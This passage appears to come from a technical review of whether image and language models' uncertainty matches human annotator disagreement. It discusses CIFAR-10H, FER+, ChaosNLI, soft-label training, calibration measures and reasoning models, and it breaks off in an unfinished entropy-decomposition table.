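Whether this is a failure depends on what the uncertainty is used for. Most of the models chose the wrong class for only eight of those 5,044 images, so someone who wants correct labels would have little reason to send them to a person. On FER+, the models were wrong on 9% of the faces where they agreed and people didn't, and on 36% of the faces where both models and people were divided. So a split among the models was a useful warning of error on the disputed faces, though an incomplete guide to people's votes.

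Singh and Pakrashi report that people and models were either both unanimous or both divided on 47% of images in CIFAR-10H and 61% in FER+. If the models' disagreements were unrelated to the annotators', these shares would be about 40% and 47%. The shares could not have exceeded 52% and 72%, because the models were unanimous much more often than people were. On both datasets, the result is a little more than halfway from chance to the maximum. Much of the apparent mismatch on CIFAR-10H arises because a group of 51 annotators has far more chances to include a dissenter than a group of eight models.

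### What a confidence threshold leaves behind

Many systems accept a prediction automatically when the model's confidence is high enough and send the rest to a person. Singh and Pakrashi tried this with a threshold of 0.95 on the average confidence of their eight networks. This threshold accepted 84.0% of the CIFAR-10H images and 49.1% of the FER+ faces. The models almost never disagreed with one another on the accepted images, but human disagreement was 0.057 on CIFAR-10H and 0.156 on FER+, on the scale from 0 to 1.

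They conclude that most of the images annotators found ambiguous fall above the threshold. Average human disagreement over the full test sets was 0.075 and 0.247, so we can also work out the results below the threshold.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean human disagreement, accepted images | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Mean human disagreement, other images (calculated) | about 0.17 | about 0.33 |
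| Share of all disagreement on accepted images (calculated) | about 64% | about 31% |

By this measure, their conclusion holds for CIFAR-10H but not for FER+, where most of the disagreement is on images that fall below the threshold and would be sent to a person. In both sets, images below the threshold were at least twice as disputed as those above it. Disputed images are therefore more likely to be sent for review, but people may still disagree about an image that passes the threshold.

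### One stray vote in 51

The four-way table treats a CIFAR-10H image with one dissenting vote the same as one with an even split. Yet if annotators slipped on, for illustration, 2% of votes, those slips alone would leave about as many images non-unanimous as CIFAR-10H has. If annotators slip equally often on every image, the true rate must be somewhat lower, because CIFAR-10H also contains ambiguous images that draw dissenting votes without any slips. But even a 1% rate would put at least one mistaken vote on about 40% of perfectly clear images.

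Slips can't account for all the dissent either. A single annotator departs from the reference label about 5% of the time. If those departures were spread evenly across images, only 7% of images would have unanimous labels, but 35.7% do, so much of the dissent must be concentrated in a smaller group of images. Collins and colleagues selected the most ambiguous images for their own study by requiring an entropy of at least 0.25, and only 886 of the 10,000 images qualified.

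Singh and Pakrashi's figures also suggest that most of the division is slight. They note that most of the disputed CIFAR-10H images fall well below the average disagreement of 0.075. Two dissenting votes out of 51 give a score of 0.07 if both are for the same class and 0.08 if they aren't. So the typical "divided" image probably has only one or two dissenters, and there is little human disagreement for eight models to miss when they all give the majority answer.

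The 21.6% figure is therefore an average over two very different groups. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 2,200 of the 6,435 divided images are truly ambiguous and the rest are clear images with stray votes. If the models split on 7.2% of those clear images, the same rate as for the unanimous ones, they must split on about half of the ambiguous ones to produce the observed total. If fewer images were ambiguous, the models' split rate on them would have to be higher. The table doesn't show how many are ambiguous, but the models probably split on seriously contested images much more often than one time in five.

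The mismatch would remain even if the stray votes were removed. In Singh and Pakrashi's plots, all eight models agreed on some CIFAR-10H images at every level of human disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Microsoft, reports a similar result with a sample that gives disputed images much more weight. The group divided CIFAR-10H into ten bands of vote entropy and drew up to 200 images from each, for a total of 1,103. They trained a small classifier on the majority labels, using image features from a larger pre-trained network. Its predictive entropy had a Pearson correlation of 0.35 with vote entropy. That is still modest, though higher than the 0.22 that Mendes and colleagues found with different networks on the ordinary mix of images.

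### What a network learns from hard labels

A network trained on hard labels has little reason to reproduce the votes, and the training loss shows why. If $q_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, the cross-entropy losses for a hard label $y$ and for a soft label with vote shares $p_k$ are

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\ln q_y, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

An image with 34 votes for cat and 17 for dog has the hard label "cat". A network that matches the votes, with two-thirds on cat and one-third on dog, has a hard-label loss of 0.41. A network that gives cat 99% has a loss of 0.01, so training on the hard label pushes the output away from the votes. With the soft label, matching the votes gives the lowest possible loss, 0.64, while giving cat 99% results in a loss of 1.54.

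A large dataset can preserve ambiguity even with hard labels. If each training photograph carried the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, photographs that look alike would often have conflicting labels, and the best single output for all of them would be the share of votes for each label. But networks are flexible enough to fit many training labels one by one instead of learning a shared output for similar images. Dataset builders also usually clean the labels first, which removes the conflicts a network could have used to learn where people disagree.

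Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, studied the effect of cleaning labels in a simplified mathematical setting with two classes and annotators who share the same underlying boundary. They proved that a classifier trained on every individual label recovers the right probabilities, given enough data. A classifier trained on majority votes instead learns roughly how likely the majority is to be correct, which is usually much higher than the chance that a single annotator is correct. If each annotator has a 60% chance of saying "cat", the majority of 51 annotators says "cat" about 93% of the time. At 70%, this rises to 99.9%. Adding annotators makes the classifier more overconfident, because in their model its scores grow in proportion to the square root of the number of votes behind each label.

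Cheng and colleagues show, however, that majority voting is more robust when the model of how annotators behave is wrong. Cleaning labels this way suits a classifier that has to find the right class better than one that has to estimate how people would vote.

Singh and Pakrashi accept much of this account, describing their networks' confident agreement as the expected result of standard training. Their results are therefore good evidence of how ordinary classifiers behave, but they don't show that networks can't learn where people disagree.

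### Why the match is closer for faces

For all eight networks, the correlation was higher on FER+ than on CIFAR-10H, even though FER+ has at most ten votes per image and CIFAR-10H has 51. Fewer votes give a noisier measure of disagreement, so without that noise the correlations on FER+ would probably be even higher.

Average disagreement about the faces is more than three times as high as on CIFAR-10H, and it ranges from unanimous faces to some with scores of around 0.65. Annotators often confuse sadness or contempt with a neutral expression. A correlation is easier to detect when items really differ, whereas in CIFAR-10H much of the ranking depends on whether an image happened to get zero, one or two stray votes.

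The networks were also less accurate on faces. The two MobileNets had accuracies of 93% and 95% on CIFAR-10H but only 78% and 79% on FER+. When a network is almost always confident, its uncertainty varies very little, mostly by tiny amounts near zero. On FER+, about half the images fell below the 0.95 confidence threshold, so the networks' uncertainty could vary much more with the votes.

Singh and Pakrashi note that the training labels were majority votes for FER+ but not for CIFAR-10H. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' result that majority votes make a classifier overconfident, but the small number of votes per face may explain the difference. If 60% of people would call a certain kind of face sad, the majority of nine annotators will do so only 73% of the time. About one in four similar faces will then get another label, so the network is trained on conflicting labels.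 With 51 votes per face, the labels would be far more consistent.

An experiment with handwritten digits gives this explanation some support. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six new annotations per image for a sample of MNIST, a standard set of digits. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers trained the same small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on soft labels. On test digits that people disagreed about, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the networks' outputs and the human labels, which is zero for a perfect match. For the best network, the divergence was 2.21 after training on the original labels and 1.66 after training on the majority labels.

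So majority labels can bring a network somewhat closer to the votes than the original labels do. This may not explain the results on faces, because FER+ and CIFAR-10H also differ in how contested the images are and how accurate the networks are. Singh and Pakrashi didn't train the same networks on one set of faces with both kinds of label, which would have separated these explanations.

### Training on the votes

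If hard labels are part of the problem, soft labels should raise the correlation. Mendes and colleagues tested this by adding some of the human votes to training as soft labels. The correlation rose on all three datasets but remained statistically insignificant on CIFAR-N. The Microsoft group and Pavlovic and colleagues made similar comparisons against training on majority labels.

| Source | Images | Correlation | Hard labels | Soft labels |
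|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-10H | Pearson | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-N | Pearson | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Mendes and colleagues | ImageNet-16H | Pearson | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10H, balanced sample | Pearson | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | MNIST digits, three networks | Spearman | 0.34 to 0.47 | 0.62 to 0.71 |

On the balanced CIFAR-10H sample, the classifier trained on votes was better at being uncertain about the same images as people, but it was no more accurate. Accuracy was 78.5% with hard labels and 78.1% with soft labels from the votes, a difference well within the variation between runs.

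The digit correlations need more caution. They relate the share of annotators who chose "unsure" at least once to the network's confidence in the correct label, which Pavlovic and colleagues measured in the last stages of training (the table leaves out the minus signs). A network trained to give a disputed digit's label a 60% probability will be less confident about that digit, so the high correlations partly reflect how well the network fitted its targets. The test digits are better evidence that the effect carries over to new images. On the disputed ones, the network's predictions diverged from the human labels by 0.67 after training on soft labels, compared with 1.66 after training on majority labels.

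For photographs, soft labels still leave most of the variation in human disagreement unexplained. A correlation of 0.34 on CIFAR-10H accounts for about 12% of it, up from 5%. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10H has votes for only 10,000 images, and a network needs many disputed pictures to learn what they have in common. Some of the unexplained variation must also be noise in the votes, which no network could predict.

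Most of these networks are small by current standards. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested a larger one, a vision transformer that classified 98.1% of the CIFAR-10H images correctly, and its confidence still did not match the human votes. After standard corrections based on a single voted label per image, the network's confidence differed by an average of 4 to 5 percentage points from the chance that a randomly drawn human label would match its prediction. Corrections that used the votes themselves reduced this gap to below 2 points. However, such corrections mostly lower the network's confidence on all images, so they can shrink the average gap without making the network much better at telling disputed images from clear ones.

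Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, may be more promising because users can tell them to say when they are unsure. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested several on ambiguous and anomalous images. Newer and larger models did better but still tended to answer confidently when instructed to. Allowing the models to abstain made them far more reliable on everyday photographs, and almost perfectly reliable in some tests. This didn't work for classifying the shapes of galaxies, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognize which pictures were unclear.

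## Do language models follow human disagreement about text?

Language models make more mistakes on items that people disagree about, but their probabilities often reflect little of that disagreement. Larger models match the split in human votes somewhat better than smaller ones. Reasoning before answering can also help, although the evidence is mixed and depends on how researchers measure a model's uncertainty.

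### One item with two "correct" labels

One item in the MNLI part of ChaosNLI pairs the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" with the hypothesis that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. Of 100 annotators, 48 chose entailment (definitely correct), 40 chose contradiction (definitely incorrect) and 12 chose neutral. The answer seems to depend on whether "sorry" is a real apology or just a way to close the subject.

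Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) report in *Lost in Inference* that Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B answered "contradiction". That answer is correct when scored against the original MNLI label, which came from five annotators, but wrong when scored against the most common answer among the 100.

### Accuracy on disputed items

Nie and colleagues tested nine of the best language models available in 2020, including BERT and RoBERTa. They trained the models on standard labeled examples (more than 900,000 for the SNLI and MNLI items), then grouped the ChaosNLI items by vote entropy. Accuracy against the majority label fell from about 0.9 on the items with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least.

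Much of this fall is unavoidable, because the majority label is unreliable when the vote is close. One αNLI item asks why a man who had become rich was poor again a year later. Forty-eight annotators chose the explanation that he spent money on extravagant things, and 52 chose the explanation that he managed his finances poorly. A model that picks the first explanation is marked wrong, even though it agrees with nearly half the annotators. If 52% of the whole population prefers the second explanation, a new crowd of 100 will have the same majority only about 65% of the time, so even a model that predicted the population's preference exactly would match the majority label on only about that share of such items.

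The original labels are an even less reliable standard. On a sample of the MNLI items, the majority label from a new crowd of 100 people matched the original label only 66% of the time. RoBERTa-large matched the original label 67% of the time on the full MNLI part, so it did as well as the crowd by that standard. But the new crowd matched the majority label of the first 100 annotators 86% of the time and RoBERTa-large only 64%, so close votes can't explain many of the model's mistakes.

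Llama 3.1 405B reached 70% on the same items four years later. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of its errors on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one.

### How close the probabilities come to the votes

A model could be wrong about a disputed item and still show uncertainty in its probabilities. Nie and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's probabilities with the distribution of human labels, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match. They also scored a uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability.

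| Average distance to the votes | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Closest of the nine models | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Furthest of the nine models | 0.321 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| A second crowd of 100 people | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

No model beat the uniform guess on the MNLI part. Most models beat it on the other two parts, but even the best was more than three times as far from the votes as the second crowd. Size didn't help much. The large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were more accurate than the small ones on all three parts, but further from the votes on MNLI.

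The item about the apology shows why a uniform guess is so hard to beat. On a contested item, confidence adds more to a model's distance from the human vote than picking the wrong label does. The uniform guess is 0.19 from the 48–12–40 vote. A model that gives 98% to entailment, the most common answer, is 0.44 away, and one that gives 98% to contradiction is 0.49 away.

These distances show that the models were overconfident, but their uncertainty could still correlate with human disagreement. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 99% on unanimous items and 90% on evenly split ones. Its probabilities on the split items are far from the votes, but it is still less confident on those items than on the unanimous ones, so its uncertainty rises with human disagreement.

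The choice of items also matters here, since the SNLI and MNLI parts leave out most of the clear ones. This favors the uniform guess, which does worst on clear items. It also narrows the range of human disagreement, which lowers correlations. If $r$ is the correlation over all items and selection shrinks the spread of human disagreement to a fraction $u$ of its original size, the correlation among the selected items is roughly

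$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

For example, this gives 0.28 when $r = 0.5$ and $u = 0.5$. A correlation that is weak on these parts of ChaosNLI could therefore be moderate across ordinary text. The αNLI part doesn't have this problem, because it contains the whole development set and most of its items are either clear or closely divided.

### Should confidence match a majority vote?

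A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, for example, 90% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ predictions into $M$ groups of similar confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

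Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in group $m$.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is misleading when "correct" means the majority label. A model that always output the exact share of votes for each class would always rank the majority label first, so its accuracy would be 100%. But on an item that splits 60–40 it would be only 60% confident, which counts as a 40-point error. The model could remove the error only by assigning 100% to the majority label, and then its output would no longer match how people voted.

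They confirmed this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. The perfect predictor of the votes had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. They then applied *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes every output less confident. This lowered RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, which looks almost perfect.

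Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the votes on each item instead. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities $f_k(x)$ and the vote shares $p_k(x)$:

$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |f_k(x) - p_k(x)|$$

By this measure, temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's error only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of items on which the model matched the votes almost exactly. Estimates based on 20 of the 100 votes came much closer to the full set of votes than RoBERTa did, with or without temperature scaling.

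*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* offers a partial answer. It measures calibration error against a label drawn at random from the votes instead of the majority label. A model that is 60% confident on a 60–40 item is then right 60% of the time, so a model whose confidence matches the votes gets a perfect score. On the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI together, RoBERTa-large had an error of 27.8 percentage points before any correction. Choosing the temperature to fit majority labels reduced this to 10.6 points, and fitting it to the votes reduced it to 3.2. A single vote per item was enough to find a good temperature.

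This solves the problem that Baan and colleagues identified, but, as with the corrections on CIFAR-10H, a low average error doesn't mean that the model is less confident on disputed items. If the top answer gets 75% of the votes on average, a model that is 75% confident about everything can score perfectly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. With the temperature fitted to majority labels, the typical gap on a single ChaosNLI item was 19 to 25 points, and it grew as human disagreement rose. The item-by-item comparison is the better test of whether a model follows disagreement.

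Calibration to a majority label can still be useful for estimating how likely a model is to pick the label most people would choose, whatever the size of the majority. High confidence in that sense is reasonable when annotators split 60–40, although with a 52–48 split, a new group of annotators might favor the other label. But it is a mistake to read the same number as the share of annotators who would agree.

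### Weak correlations for sentiment, emotion and hate speech

Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet to classify emotions in online comments, sentiment in film reviews and hate speech in social media posts. They then computed the Pearson correlation between predictive entropy and vote entropy. The methods include label smoothing, which moves a small, fixed share of every training label to the other classes. The table shows averages across the three models.

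| Method | Emotion | Sentiment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| MC dropout | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Label smoothing | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Training on the votes | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Among the methods that used only majority labels, deep ensembles did best overall, with MC dropout slightly ahead on hate speech. But the correlations are weak. When Alies and colleagues used the ensemble's uncertainty to sort items into "ambiguous" and "not ambiguous", the sorting was wrong 41% of the time, compared with 51% for random scores.

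Noise in the votes probably accounts for some of this, since the datasets average only about three to six votes per item. If that noise weakened correlations as much as cutting ChaosNLI to three votes per item did, the ensemble's 0.22 on emotions would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.5. The effect is probably smaller here, because these datasets mix clear items with disputed ones, and even a few votes are often enough to tell the two apart.

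The film reviews also show that distance and correlation can rank methods differently. Label smoothing brought the outputs closer to the votes than a deep ensemble did (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.084 compared with 0.115), but the ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with human disagreement. Smoothing makes a model less confident about everything, which reduces the distance but does little to identify the disputed reviews.

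### Questions about pictures

*Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) studied visual question answering, in which people or models answer a written question about an image. Ten annotators answered each question and marked whether they were confident in their answer with yes, maybe or no. Lan and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how unsure the annotators were. The accuracy of BEiT3, the strongest model they tested, fell from 0.92 on the most certain third to 0.76 on the least certain. Yet the total variation distance between its answers and the human answers shrank slightly, from 0.46 to 0.42.

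The second result needs caution because Lan and colleagues built the human distribution by averaging the confidence of everyone who gave the same answer, without counting how many people gave it. In their example, two annotators answered "blue and gray", one confidently and one with a "maybe", while one confident annotator answered "blue". "Blue and gray" gets a weight of 0.27, less than the 0.36 for "blue". A model trained to predict the most common answer would look far from this distribution even if it matched the votes well.

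Their calibration test supports Baan and colleagues more clearly. Calibrating BEiT3's confidence to its accuracy increased its distance from the human answers from 0.44 to 0.49, while calibrating it to the distribution of human answers reduced the distance to 0.34. The accuracy score gives full credit for any answer that at least three of the ten annotators gave, so matching it made the model more confident.

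### Larger language models

Most current language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, rather than choosing from a fixed set of classes. Researchers therefore need a way to turn the models' output into probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. One way is to label the options A, B and C and compare the probabilities the model gives to each letter.

Madaan and colleagues did this with six base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had further training to follow instructions. Three were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and three were from the French company Mistral. On ChaosNLI, the six models' probabilities were closer to the votes than either a uniform guess or the 2020 models' probabilities. Larger models came closer than smaller ones, and in two models that the researchers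 trained from scratch, the distance shrank steadily during training. It was still much larger than the distance between two human crowds.

So scale helped here, unlike in 2020, but it isn't obvious that the larger models had learned more about disagreement. On the SNLI part, the Llama models were closer to the human votes than RoBERTa-large was, yet Llama 3.1 405B matched the majority label only 67% of the time, compared with 79% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa had trained on hundreds of thousands of hard labels for this task, which teaches confidence as well as accuracy, while the Llama models saw only a few examples in the prompt. Part of the Llama models' advantage may be that they hadn't been trained to be so confident about inference items.

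### Asking for a percentage

A more direct method is to ask a model what share of people would choose each answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with sampling, in which the model answers the same question ten times and the researchers count the answers. The paper uses five yes-or-no tasks: one on hate speech, three on emotions and one on which of two chatbot responses is more helpful.

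Their first measure is the Pearson correlation between the variance of the human votes and the variance that the model's estimate implies. If a share $p$ of people say yes, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is zero for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split. Their second measure is the average absolute difference between the estimated and actual shares.

Stated percentages did better than sampling in 95% of comparisons on the first measure and 92.5% on the second. Sampling was better only for predicting the majority label, which makes sense because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that correctly estimated a 60–40 split should give the majority answer all ten times, which would make the item look undisputed.

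The best stated estimates correlated only moderately with the votes. Without examples in the prompt, the highest correlation on each task ranged from 0.18 for ambiguous emotions to 0.46 for hate speech. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, did better on four of the five tasks after training on thousands of human vote shares, reaching 0.55 on hate speech. The exception was chatbot responses, where its correlation was 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best language model. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) trained language models on ChaosNLI's votes.

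Larger models usually gave better estimates, but size helped least often on items where people strongly disagreed. Across models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, greater size improved predictions of the majority label in 87% of settings and the correlation with human variance in 73%. It improved the estimated label shares on items with strong disagreement in only 57%.

*EVADE* (2025) estimates disagreement by having language models write explanations for different labels, then removing explanations that seem invalid. The remaining labels matched the ChaosNLI votes more closely than the unfiltered ones, especially with larger models, but very strict filtering made the match worse again.

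### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This could help a model consider several readings of a text or push it toward a single conclusion.

Ni and colleagues compared two kinds of model built from the same base models, one trained mainly on human ratings of its responses and the other, the DeepSeek-R1 series, trained to reason at length on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. On items where a third to half of the annotators were in the minority, the reasoning-trained models did better in only 18% of comparisons. However, writing out a chain of thought first helped the models trained mainly on human ratings in 70% of comparisons.

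The table gives the average error in the estimated share on those disputed items, calculated across the five tasks and all model sizes.

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary model, chain of thought | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning training harms the prediction of disagreement, but the averages suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. Without examples, the reasoning-trained models did slightly better than ordinary models that answered immediately, but worse than ordinary models that reasoned first. With examples, they did worst of the three. Forcing them to reason for longer helped little.

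A possible explanation comes from 40 cases in which the largest reasoning-trained model and the largest ordinary model gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model's text was mostly about the annotation guidelines and was written as if everyone would apply them in the same way. The ordinary model's text said more about differences between people. Training on problems with one checkable answer may contribute to this difference, but these 40 cases can't show that it does.

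On the disputed items, all of these methods do worse on average than guessing "50%" every time. The true share always lies between one-third and two-thirds, so that guess would be off by at most 0.167, and every average error in the table is larger. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models had no information that the researchers had selected disputed items. Still, the outcome resembles the 2020 result on MNLI, in that the models' estimates didn't reflect how contested the items were.

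In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. The models had 20 to 70 billion parameters and included versions of Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. For each item, they recorded the model's scores for the letters A, B and C before and after its chain of thought. Reasoning brought the outputs closer to the human votes in 19 of 21 comparisons. It raised accuracy for all seven models on SNLI and αNLI, but lowered it for five of the seven on MNLI.

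The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because of how Chen and colleagues calculated the probabilities. A model's raw scores are called logits, and the usual conversion, *softmax*, exponentiates them before dividing each by the total. Logits of 20, 18 and 15 would become about 88%, 12% and 1%. Chen and colleagues instead divided each logit by the sum of the logits, which gives 38%, 34% and 28%. They wanted to avoid changing the entropy of the scores, but their method makes almost every output close to a uniform guess.

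Their reported figures also appear to be squared distances, although their formula includes the square root. If they were not squared, the best MNLI figure would mean that the model matches people as closely as two human crowds match each other, which is implausible for outputs this flat. The last column contains the squares of the 2020 average distances for the uniform guess, which are lower limits on its average squared distances.

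| Distance to the votes, seven models | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Uniform guess (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.077–0.095 | 0.072–0.083 | at least 0.091 |
| SNLI | 0.124–0.145 | 0.115–0.127 | at least 0.147 |
| αNLI | 0.094–0.112 | 0.080–0.095 | at least 0.103 |

If that reading is right, all seven models did slightly better than the uniform guess after reasoning. The figures don't measure how well the models' ordinary, much more confident probabilities would match the votes.

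Chen and colleagues then gave each model the chains of thought that the other models had written. On MNLI, the choice of chain of thought explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of answering model explained 83% of the variation in distance to the human votes. When the researchers cut the chains of thought short, the influence on accuracy appeared mostly near the end, where the answer usually appears. They conclude that reasoning determines which answer a model ranks first but has little effect on how the model spreads probability over the alternatives.

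The finding about accuracy is convincing, but the finding about probabilities may partly result from the calculation, since flattened outputs can change only slightly, whatever the text. Chen and colleagues checked their MNLI result using softmax at a temperature of 10 and got a similar answer, but that setting turns the same example logits into 41%, 34% and 25%, which is almost as flat. A check at normal temperature would be more informative.

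### Changing the prompt and asking for confidence

Researchers can also test whether a model's answer changes when they reword the instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models, giving each one 64 versions of the prompt for every text. For most of the models, the answers varied substantially more on texts that human coders disagreed about. This instability differs from disagreement between separately trained models, but it suggests that a model can answer inconsistently on disputed texts even when it looks confident each time.

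Models' stated confidence also falls when human raters disagree. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) asked three small models to score educational assessments and say how confident they were. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 when human raters agreed and 0.83 when they split. GPT Nano's averages were 0.82 and 0.77, and Gemini Lite's were 0.99 and 0.98, a difference that would be almost useless as a warning. A small drop is not necessarily a failure, since Riedler and colleagues found that people also stay fairly confident on items that divide them.

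These signals work better on some datasets than on others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found a stronger link between model uncertainty and human disagreement in datasets where the models less often chose labels that no annotator had chosen. It also found that smaller models were more confident overall. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that confident language-model outputs can indicate agreement among annotators, but the strength of this link differed between models and datasets. Anyone using a model's uncertainty to find disputed texts would therefore first need to collect some repeated human labels for their task.

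## Do disputed labels mark inputs where training leaves behavior open?

Human disagreement is a weak guide to where separately trained models will behave differently. Models tend to differ more on disputed items, but much of this may be because they are less certain about those items. They can also differ on inputs that people find easy.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with an epidemic model that has two unknown numbers: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, infections grow by 0.2 per day with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and also with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2.5$. But at the outbreak's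 peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 6% in the second. The forecast a fitting program returns depends on where it starts its search.

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so training leaves much more of its behavior open. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that two models trained on the same data can disagree if training involves chance and has more than one possible solution.

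D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge image collection, by training each one further on ImageNet. They tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as blur, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the highest corruption intensity.

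| Test images | ResNet50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on corrupted ones.

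Two equally accurate networks can also be wrong about different images, so comparing their accuracy misses many differences between them. Pairs of ResNet50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. Some of this increase comes from the choice of classes, since the copies differed on 25% (ResNet50) and 9% (BiT) of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the classes that also appear in ObjectNet.

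Disagreement between copies tends to rise with their error rate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical diagnosis, describes the known pattern that two networks in a well-calibrated group disagree on about as many inputs as one of them gets wrong. In D'Amour and colleagues' results, disagreement was only about half to two-thirds of the error rate, so the copies must have shared many of their mistakes.

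Comparing copies can't reveal a mistake they all make. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicts the label in those photographs, so every copy may learn to use it and then fail on photographs without ink. D'Amour and colleagues don't count this as underspecification, because the training data favor the wrong solution instead of leaving the choice open.

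In another of their experiments, the training data did leave behavior open. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed in the last stage of training. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type that wasn't in it. A new camera may not make an eye any harder for a doctor to grade, so networks could differ like this even when doctors agree.

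### One bit of uncertainty, with different causes

Researchers can measure how far a group of models differs on an input by splitting the entropy of the group's average prediction. If model $m$ outputs the probabilities $q_m$ and there are $M$ models, then

$$\underbrace{H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} q_m\right]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[q_m]}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{between-model part}}$$

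The between-model part $I$ is a *mutual information*, the average amount someone would learn about the predicted label by finding out which model made the prediction. Many researchers use the average entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and $I$ to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

The table applies the formula to four groups of models that classify a pet as a cat or a dog. All values except the predictions are in bits.

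| Half the models (cat/dog) | Other half (cat/dog) | Total | Average entropy | Between-model part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
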